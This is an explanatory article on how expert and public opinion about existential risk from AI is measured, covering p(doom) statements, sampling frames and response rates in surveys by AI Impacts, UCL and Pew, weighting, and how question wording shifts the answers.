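# How expert opinion on AI risk is measured and represented in surveys, consensus platforms and opinion maps

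## What is being measured, and with what kinds of tool

Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases, and public discussion relies heavily on expert opinion instead. Since the early 2010s, researchers, forecasters and campaigners have built tools to collect these opinions, including questionnaires, panels that revise their answers in rounds, voting platforms, collections of quotations and open letters. Many people in the field also volunteer a single percentage, called their p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

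### The September 2026 episode

P(doom) reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced his resignation on X and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon's opening post had drawn over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that week, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the count at 169 million on September 13.

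Insiders had exchanged such figures for years. Axios lists 10–20% from the Nobel-winning AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The article explains that people inside a lab may say 10% to mean they are enormously uncertain about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

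A figure like Hubinger's records what one person was willing to state, on one day, about the event that person had in mind. Hubinger meant the death of all humans, while Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly". Benthall (2026) took the title *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase used by Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, and questioned which outcomes are as bad as extinction. Speakers also give different deadlines, or none, and one person's answers can change over time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton putting the chance at 10% over twenty years and also, at a question-and-answer session in April 2024, at more than 50%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton's number was 10–20% in August 2026, and that he told CNN that anybody who gives such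 estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

Retelling can also change an estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported Hubinger's "more than 10%" as 10% and added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that was not in the original sentence. A week later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed the deadline from the next decade to 2030.

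*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability, meaning a person's degree of belief, with no standard method for arriving at it. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that humanity has never gone extinct, so frequentists, who define a probability as the rate at which something happens over many trials, have no data to estimate it from. Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining many such hunches yields one more baseless number. Even if p(doom) doesn't show how large the risk is, it can be good evidence of what a person believes, which is worth knowing when that person heads alignment research at a leading lab. But this is true only when the answer reports the person's belief, and often it does not.

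### Belief, concern, policy preference and public stance

A factual belief about AI risk is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Concern is how much the prospect troubles someone, and it does not follow from the probability. According to AISafety.info, Lina Khan called herself an optimist while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, then gave a p(doom) of 15%. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" caused alarm.

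A policy preference is a view about what governments or companies should do. It depends on values, costs and what one expects competitors to do, as well as on the risk. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Yet, as paddo notes, Coxon had floated a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, and Amodei had written in an essay the day before that pacing development does not mean halting training. The two men would give similar answers to a question about the danger but different answers to one about a ban.

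A public stance is what someone chooses to say to an audience. Coxon claimed that executives soften their words for the press and express fear in private. Others suspect exaggeration. In a Politico poll that month, 26% of Americans took AI leaders' extinction warnings for marketing, while about half thought the leaders meant them, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). AISafety.info also relays a criticism from a writer named King that professing a high p(doom) signals membership in a particular social group. Stated figures can therefore be higher or lower than what people privately believe, and a tool that uses only public statements cannot correct for the difference.

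News coverage of the same Politico poll shows how easily belief in a risk can be confused with fear of it. The polling firm, Public First, asked 2,064 US adults how big the risk is that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity, and 63% answered "moderate" or higher. The headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) described this belief as fear, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described it as terror. In a separate question on policy, 48% favoured a pause in development, so at least 15% of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause.

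In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but only 30% chose the option of stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that most want to slow development without stopping it.

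### Six instruments

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) defines expert elicitation as a set of formal methods for extracting and combining expert judgments into probability estimates. Only some of the tools in use fit this definition.

A mass survey gives many people the same questionnaire, which they usually answer once, alone, and without seeing anyone else's answers. The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, and the Quinnipiac and Politico polls are the equivalent for the public.

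A Delphi study runs in rounds. Anonymous panellists give ratings and reasons, read those of the others, and may then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues argue in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this clears up disagreements that came only from misunderstood definitions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts a modified version, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates as a group, and then revise them. The researchers combine only the revised estimates.

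A forecasting panel gives probabilities for defined events, and the organisers can later score some of these forecasts against what happened. Such panels often include superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The events tend to be defined more precisely than in casual talk of doom. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) reports that the 2022 forecasting tournament defined an existential catastrophe as one in which fewer than 5,000 humans survive.

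Participants in an agree-or-disagree map write short statements and vote on them. Software such as Polis then places people who voted alike close together and draws the resulting groups. The map shows who agrees with whom, and it doesn't have to include probabilities.

On a board of attributed positions, an editor, a user or a language model reads a public figure's words and assigns that person an answer, so the person doesn't have to fill in a form. FindingConsensus.AI and YouCongress both work this way. Plain collections of quotations are similar and can also misattribute views. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, the entry for the alignment researcher Jan Leike has a figure of "more than 10 percent", but those words appear in the interviewer's turn.

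A signed statement gives people a fixed text to sign or not sign. The best-known example, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both sign sincerely. A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because the person may have disagreed or may never have been asked.

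### From the 2016 survey to the tools of 2026

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled smaller groups of experts in the early 2010s for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first large survey of AI researchers in May and June 2016, and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Most of the questions were about when machines would fold laundry, drive trucks, or do every task better and more cheaply than people. A small part of the survey was about risk, with one question measuring beliefs about how good or bad the long-run outcome would be and another measuring a policy preference, whether society should give safety research more priority.

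Over the following years, AI risk became a subject of study in its own right. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. By May 2023, AI Impacts had listed six surveys of AI experts on risks from advanced AI, and two more of specialists in AI safety and governance. Hundreds of AI figures signed the CAIS statement in 2023 (Geudens, 2026, *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*). AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers the same year. By then, The New York Times was calling p(doom) a "morbid new statistic".

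In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study. By 2026 voting maps and boards showing who holds which position were in use alongside the older methods, and researchers had begun to ask whether language models could replace the experts. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* were divided on this. Human experts are scarce and expensive, and few know both AI development and the fields where harm might occur, but using language models instead is new, and nobody has shown that their estimates are valid.

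### The chain from people to picture

Although some skip a step, these tools all follow the same sequence: choose people, pose a question, record or infer the answers, group them, weight them, and display the result. Each step involves a decision that often isn't visible in the final percentage or chart.

Measuring expert opinion starts with choosing whom to ask. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 machine learning authors, whereas one of the surveys that AI Impacts lists went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. A newspaper could call either group "AI experts". The next step is wording the question, which may or may not specify the event and the deadline. Recording the answer is easy when a respondent types a number into a box, but much harder when an editor has to find the number in an interview.

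Participants can be grouped by country, profession or voting pattern. Their opinions are also weighted, even when nobody mentions it. Counting every survey reply once is a choice to weight them equally, and an editor who selects ten quotations gives everyone not quoted a weight of zero.

The way a result is displayed can obscure distinctions made when it was measured. In the article that explains p(doom), Scribner also includes a chart from the Delphi study, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at the top. Musk's p(doom) of around 20% appears a little further down. In the study, catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. That is far short of the end of humanity, so the two figures are estimates of different outcomes, even though they look nearly identical.

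Hubinger's post falls short at several steps in this chain. Nobody selected him as a respondent, no question defined the event, his answer gave a lower bound but no upper bound, and it got its weight from a colleague's resignation and X's algorithms.

### Median, mean, response rate and distribution

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. In 2016 it was 352 out of 1,634, or 21%. A low rate seriously distorts the results only if the people who don't answer think differently from those who do.

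Aggregation combines many answers into one figure, usually the median or the mean. Suppose five people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 15.6%. If the most worried person moves from 60% to 90%, the median stays at 5% but the mean rises to 21.6%. Real answers on AI risk are lopsided in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A headline writer could correctly use either figure.

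A probability distribution divides 100% among all the possible outcomes. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to do this across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For dates, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points, such as the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. They then fitted a curve to each respondent's points and averaged the curves.

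One person's probability distribution is easy to confuse with the spread of answers across a group. If a panel's mean probability of catastrophe is 10%, every member may have answered 10%, or one in ten may be certain of disaster while the rest rule it out. An opinion poll's margin of error, which was 2.2 percentage points in Politico's poll, estimates how far the result might differ from the whole population's answer because of who happened to be sampled. It doesn't account for badly worded questions or measure how uncertain the future is. Saeri and colleagues give a similar caution about their own percentages, which they say "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

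## Who is asked, and who answers

More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favour slowing or stopping work on frontier AI, the most capable systems, as Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). The people running a survey like this decide who counts as an AI researcher. A pollster can find doctors through a medical register, but AI has no licensing body or register, so each research team has to draw up its own list of people to invite, called the sampling frame.

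A survey of conference authors would describe only conference authors, even if everyone replied. Most people who are invited never reply, so readers also have to guess how far they agree with the people who answered.

### Four sampling frames

AI Impacts defines expertise by publication. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports its newest results, from the 2024 wave of its survey, which again went to people who had published at top AI venues. AI Impacts describes that wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, uses the 2023 wave to explain and defend the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and says the other waves are very similar.

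The 2022 survey covered authors from two machine learning conferences. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues expanded this to six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They wrote to everyone whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people, and AI Impacts gives the response rate as 15%. Authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the choice of technical venue seems to matter little.

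That does not help with people who publish elsewhere. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that the sampling frame leaves out FAccT and AIES, which she calls the top venues for AI and ethics. Grace and colleagues concede that the people on their list, though experts in AI research, may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI.

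A team at University College London (UCL) drew on a broader group. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers that may not yet have been peer reviewed. The papers came from four subject categories (AI, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language) and had 165,226 authors. In June 2024 the team emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The pool included scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. The team hoped that arXiv would also reach people in companies and the public sector, but 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

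The response rate of the UCL survey depends on what counts as a response. People started 7,595 questionnaires, or 7.6% of the number invited, which is the rate the team reports. They completed 5,318 (5.3%), and the team analysed only the 4,260 (4.3%) that were completed with recorded consent. AI Impacts quotes a rate of 4% when it compares the survey unfavourably with its own. The definition matters much less for the AI Impacts survey, where 15% of those contacted entered at least one answer and 14% reached the last question.

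Grace also complains that the UCL team was not transparent about how it chose its population. That may have been fair when the team first reported its results, in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), but the 2026 paper gives the categories, dates and counts. Another of Grace's complaints still stands, because the team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer but reports no attempt to measure how they differ from everyone else.

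The best-known UCL result is that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worries them most about AI. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%. The different questions are a likelier reason for this contrast than the different samples, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation. The differences the UCL team found between groups are also too small to explain a large gap between surveys. Among researchers who think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who do not. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the 3% figure was much the same in universities and in industry.

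Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, drew its experts from business and ethics as well as technical research. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its staff listed everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York, and included FAccT and AIES, the two venues missing from the AI Impacts sampling frame. Removing people who lived outside the United States left 8,377 names, and the staff found email addresses for 7,933 of them.

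Pew's first 600 invitations, in August 2024, produced very few completed questionnaires. Pew waited for the academic year to start, rewrote the invitation to emphasise the topic more, and tested a $25 gift card on half of a batch of 400 people before offering it to everyone. In the end 1,013 people answered. Emphasising the topic may raise the response rate, but possibly by attracting people who already care about it. The respondents were also less senior than the word "expert" suggests: 40% were students, and 68% had spent less than ten years working on or studying AI.

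The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed their guests instead. In February 2026, before the summit, they asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The published data cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median answer from AI authors in 2023.

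| Survey | Who was on the list | Invited | Answers analysed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six technical venues | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% (7.6% including everyone who started) |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | US-based authors and speakers at 21 conferences | 7,933 | 1,013 | 12% |
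| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | People attending the summit | – | 59 | – |

One commenter on the summit results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a certain cluster of ideas, recommended memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, polled the guests, and then presented the answers as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". The commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed groups with a different outlook, such as campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers, and doubted that everyone at such a gathering is a leader.

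An organiser replied that selecting for concern about existential risk was fair for an event on that subject. The organiser added that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any. These points reasonably answer the charge that the reading shaped the results, but the organiser largely conceded the criticism of the guest list. The organisers had themselves warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention. The 25% is useful evidence of what that community believes, but it shouldn't appear in a headline about "AI experts".

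People who choose to attend a public event on AI risk can be even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event, about three times the mean for the AI Impacts question that the researchers adapted. The researchers name self-selection as a likely cause of the difference, along with changes to the wording and answer format and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

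### How AI Impacts defends its median

A list of authors at technical venues does not select for concern about extinction in the way the summit's guest list does. But worried authors might still be more likely to answer, which would raise the median. Grace gives several arguments against this charge of nonresponse bias.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People who opened the questionnaire could look at three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Some recipients may have recognised the organisations behind the survey, so in 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Response rates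 before reminders were 8–9% for all of them. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, but a strong effect would probably have been visible.

AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 each, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. Payment gives people a reason to answer even if the subject doesn't interest them, which should make the respondents more like the full list. The response rate was 15%, which is not unusually low. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but rates fell as lists grew, to around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The survey could still have as much nonresponse bias as others with similar response rates.

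Sceptics did not abandon the survey in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page on demographics, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Each version of the extinction questions has far fewer answers than the survey has respondents because AI Impacts gave different versions to different people at random, not because most respondents skipped them, as some readers had assumed.

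For the 2023 survey, Grace's team looked up demographic details for many people who had not replied. Women answered at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the list. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia answered at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate made the results slightly less alarming.

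The most persuasive part of the defence concerns respondents who had thought little about the subject. The team asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal", the top option, which puts a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. These respondents are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to publicise a danger they had barely thought about.

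This test deals well with the concern that enthusiasts were more likely to respond, but it can't rule out that people who find the subject silly, or who dislike where such surveys lead, stayed away. If they did, their opinions are missing from every subgroup. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, refused to take part because he objected to the questions. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only twelve used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems. Mitchell was also invited but didn't answer because the survey was extra work requested by strangers. Mitchell suspects that people with less email, who tend to be junior, are more likely to reply.

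### What a 15% response can establish

Dropout makes little difference to the median answer, even if the people who quit are the least worried. Suppose that 100 people start the survey and the five least worried quit. The person who was 50th from the bottom is now 45th out of 95, so the true median is at about the 47th percentile of the answers received. If another 5%, again the least worried, then skip the question, the true median moves to about the 45th percentile. Grace reports that the answer at both points is still 5%. So many people gave exactly that figure that a small shift in percentile doesn't change the answer.

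The people who never started are a much bigger gap. Out of every 100 people invited, about 15 answered. A median of 5% means that at least half of those 15 gave a probability of 5% or more, which is 7.5 people. The other 85 gave no answer at all. If q is the share of those 85 who would have said 5% or more, then the share of everyone on the list who would say so is

7.5% + 0.85 × q

The share of the whole list who would say 5% or more could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the people who didn't answer would say so, to 92.5%, if all of them would. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the nonrespondents. For the median of the whole list to be 5% or higher, about half of the nonrespondents would have to say 5% or more.

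Neither extreme is plausible, so it is more useful to ask how strongly opinion would have to influence who replies. Suppose "worried" authors, those who would give 5% or more, are r times as likely to reply as the others. Because the respondents split about evenly between the two groups, the worried share of the list must then be about 1/(1 + r).

| How many times likelier worried authors are to reply (r) | Worried authors who reply | Other authors who reply | Worried share of the whole list |
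|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 12.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 11% | 33% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 9 | 75% | 8% | 10% |

The gap in response rates that AI Impacts measured between men and women corresponds to an r of roughly 1.5. If worried authors were more likely to reply by the same ratio, 40% of the authors on the list would put the risk at 5% or more, and the true median would be somewhat below 5%. The exact median is therefore sensitive to who replies, but the broader claim that a large minority of published AI researchers take the possibility seriously is much less so. For only one in ten authors to be worried, three-quarters of the worried authors would have to have replied, compared with one in twelve of the rest, even though the invitation did not mention risk.

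AI Impacts could narrow the range further by paying some of the people on the list much more than $50 and estimating the effect, as Grace suggests. If the extra people who answered gave lower probabilities than the original respondents, that would be direct evidence of bias, and the size of the difference would help in estimating the opinions of those who still hadn't replied.

### Why pollsters can weight the public

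Polls of the general public often have lower response rates than any of these expert surveys. Pew compared its experts with 5,410 US adults from a standing panel. Of the people Pew invited to its recruitment surveys, 11% answered. Of those it then asked to join the panel, 73% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active at the time of this survey. Of the panel members asked to take this survey, 91% did. Multiplying these four rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%.

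Pew can still present the result as an estimate for the whole country because it recruits from a random sample of home addresses, using a postal file that covers at least 90% of the population. It also knows a great deal about that population, so it can correct a lopsided sample.

The basic method of correction is post-stratification. The pollster divides respondents into groups whose true size is known, then counts each group in proportion to that size. Suppose a poll reaches 700 men and 300 women in a country where half of adults are women, and 22% of the men and 12% of the women expect AI to have a positive impact. (These are the percentages that Pew found among US men and women.) The raw result is

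0.7 × 22% + 0.3 × 12% = 19%

This is too high, because the poll has too many men. The pollster gives each man a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and each woman a weight of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. Each sex now makes up half of the total:

0.5 × 22% + 0.5 × 12% = 17%

Pew does this with many characteristics at once. It takes figures on age, sex, education, race and region from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and also adjusts for party affiliation, religion, internet use and volunteering.

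Pew left its expert sample unweighted because nobody has counted AI experts. Its staff warn that the results represent only the views of the people who responded. Differences by gender show how much weighting could matter. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The published figure for all experts is 56%, but the sample was 74% men and 21% women. If women make up a tenth of the field, as they do of the AI Impacts list, weighting by gender would give about 60%. If they make up half, it would give just under 50%. Choosing between these estimates requires deciding who belongs to the field, and the proportion of women may well differ between ethics and machine learning conferences.

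A survey team could weight its respondents to match its own list, and AI Impacts has collected some of the demographic data needed to do this. The adjusted results would represent authors at six venues more accurately, but they would still not cover experts who publish elsewhere.

Weighting corrects for differences between groups, but in surveys of both experts and the public, it assumes that within each group the people who answered think like those who didn't. If worried women are more likely to reply than other women, giving every woman's answer more weight will make the bias worse. Pollsters reduce this problem by adjusting for characteristics closely linked to opinion, such as party affiliation in American politics. For AI risk, a comparable characteristic might be whether someone expects AGI soon, but no official source records how many researchers do.

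Pew reports a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points for the experts, the standard figure for a random sample of about 1,000 people. But Pew invited everyone on its list for whom it had an address, so chance played little part in who was invited. Most of the uncertainty comes from who chose to answer, which the margin of error does not include.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

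Pew put many of the same questions to both groups between August and October 2024.

| Share who… | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| are more concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
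| think it extremely or very likely that AI will cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years | 20% | 35% |
| think such harm unlikely | 46% | 18% |
| are extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| are extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The gaps between experts and the public on general outlook are too large for the sample's composition to explain. Women were the least positive large group of experts in Pew's tables, yet 36% of them expected a positive impact, compared with 17% of the general public. Bias within groups would have to be very large to reverse that difference.

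The UCL team also found that researchers were more positive about AI than the public. In its survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. This comparison is looser than Pew's because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered about a year later, although the team found no substantial differences between researchers in the UK and elsewhere.

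Experts and the public are much closer on specific harms and regulation. In Pew's data, the two groups worry about false information at similar rates, and 55% of each are highly concerned about biased decisions. The UCL researchers and the UK public picked the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Experts can therefore be far more optimistic than the public about AI overall and still want about as much regulation.

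None of Pew's questions in the table measures belief in existential risk. "Major harm to humans" could mean extinction, but a respondent might equally have been thinking of mass unemployment or a series of fatal accidents. The 20% includes only experts who consider such harm extremely or very likely, not those who consider it somewhat likely. An expert who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% could sincerely have told Pew that major harm was unlikely.

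## How the wording of a question changes the answer

The 5% in the AI Impacts survey is the median of the respondents' answers. Each respondent had to decide what event the question described, imagine how it might come about, and turn a vague sense of its likelihood into a percentage. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace's team tried to find out how people do this by having test respondents think aloud as they read draft questions. The team also assigned different versions of some questions at random, so any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the question.

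To turn the typed answers into data, Grace and colleagues changed "<20" to 20 and recorded "never" as 100 million years. They discarded answers in which the chance of having reached a milestone fell over time, which is impossible. In 2023, 206 people gave at least one such answer.

### Three versions of the extinction question

Near the end of the 2023 survey, each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction. All three began "What probability do you put on", followed by a cause and the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version also included a deadline.

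| Cause | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

According to Scientific American, the headlines that followed all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They left out the other half of the outcome, in which people could survive but lose all control over their future. Grace acknowledges that the survey can't isolate the probability of literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their written comments.

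The question about losing control drew the highest answers, although it describes a narrower event than the general question about AI advances. The general question covers extinction from losing control of AI, but also extinction that AI advances cause in other ways, for instance if someone used AI to design a pathogen. The narrower event therefore can't be more likely than the broader one, yet its median was twice that of the general question in both 2022 and 2023.

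Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Chance is a poor explanation, because with samples of this size it would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means less than once in a hundred times. Grace and colleagues don't explain the difference, but at least two reasons are plausible. Naming a specific cause can make a disaster easier to imagine and so seem more likely, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Some people may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans were unable to control AI, a probability that most people would put higher.

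The medians exaggerate the effect. People favour round numbers, so the median tends to be 5% or 10% rather than a value in between, and it reaches 10% only if at least half of respondents answer 10% or more. The share who did was 47% on the general question and 51% on the loss-of-control question. That difference of about four percentage points was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only a fifth.

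Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference. The median stayed at 5% and the mean was 1.8 points lower, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Respondents may expect nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

Every respondent also answered a broader question earlier in the survey. The team asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, with 38% of respondents giving it 10% or more.

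The mean of these answers was lower than the 16.2% mean for the general extinction question. One would expect it to be higher, because "extremely bad" covers other calamities as well as extinction, and the question assumes that such powerful machines will arrive. The answer format is a likely reason. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so someone who gave 40% to disaster had only 60% left for the other four. The direct questions about extinction didn't show respondents any alternatives.

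The choice of question affects whether researchers appear to have become less worried. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean answer to the general extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Some changes in wording make almost no difference. In 2023, the team asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, and showed half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models. The example could have made safety research seem more relevant to present-day problems and increased support among people sceptical of extinction risk, but the two groups gave practically the same answers. Overall, 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority.

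### One milestone, two dates

Wording has had a larger effect on the survey's dates. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions refer to what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116.

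An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. The 69-year gap is therefore very hard to defend as a considered view of the future. The dates were also more than 60 years apart in 2016 and 2022. The gap is much smaller at the early end, where the forecasts give a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

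Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they note two differences between the questions besides the definitions. They told only the respondents asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before asking about full automation, they also asked respondents to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last automated. The most common category named for that last occupation was computing and mathematics, the closest to the respondents' own work. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead respondents to choose a later date for all jobs.

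A third method produced an even earlier estimate. The team asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, for example, it would need another 15 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years (2047) for high-level machine intelligence and 93 years (2116) for full automation of labor. These projections concern separate fields, so they do not give a date for machines that can do everything, but they fit 2047 much better than 2116.

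The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The others got fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within each. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away in the fixed-probability group and 34 years away in the fixed-period group. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, whose separate forecasts would have been about 2040 and 2057. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

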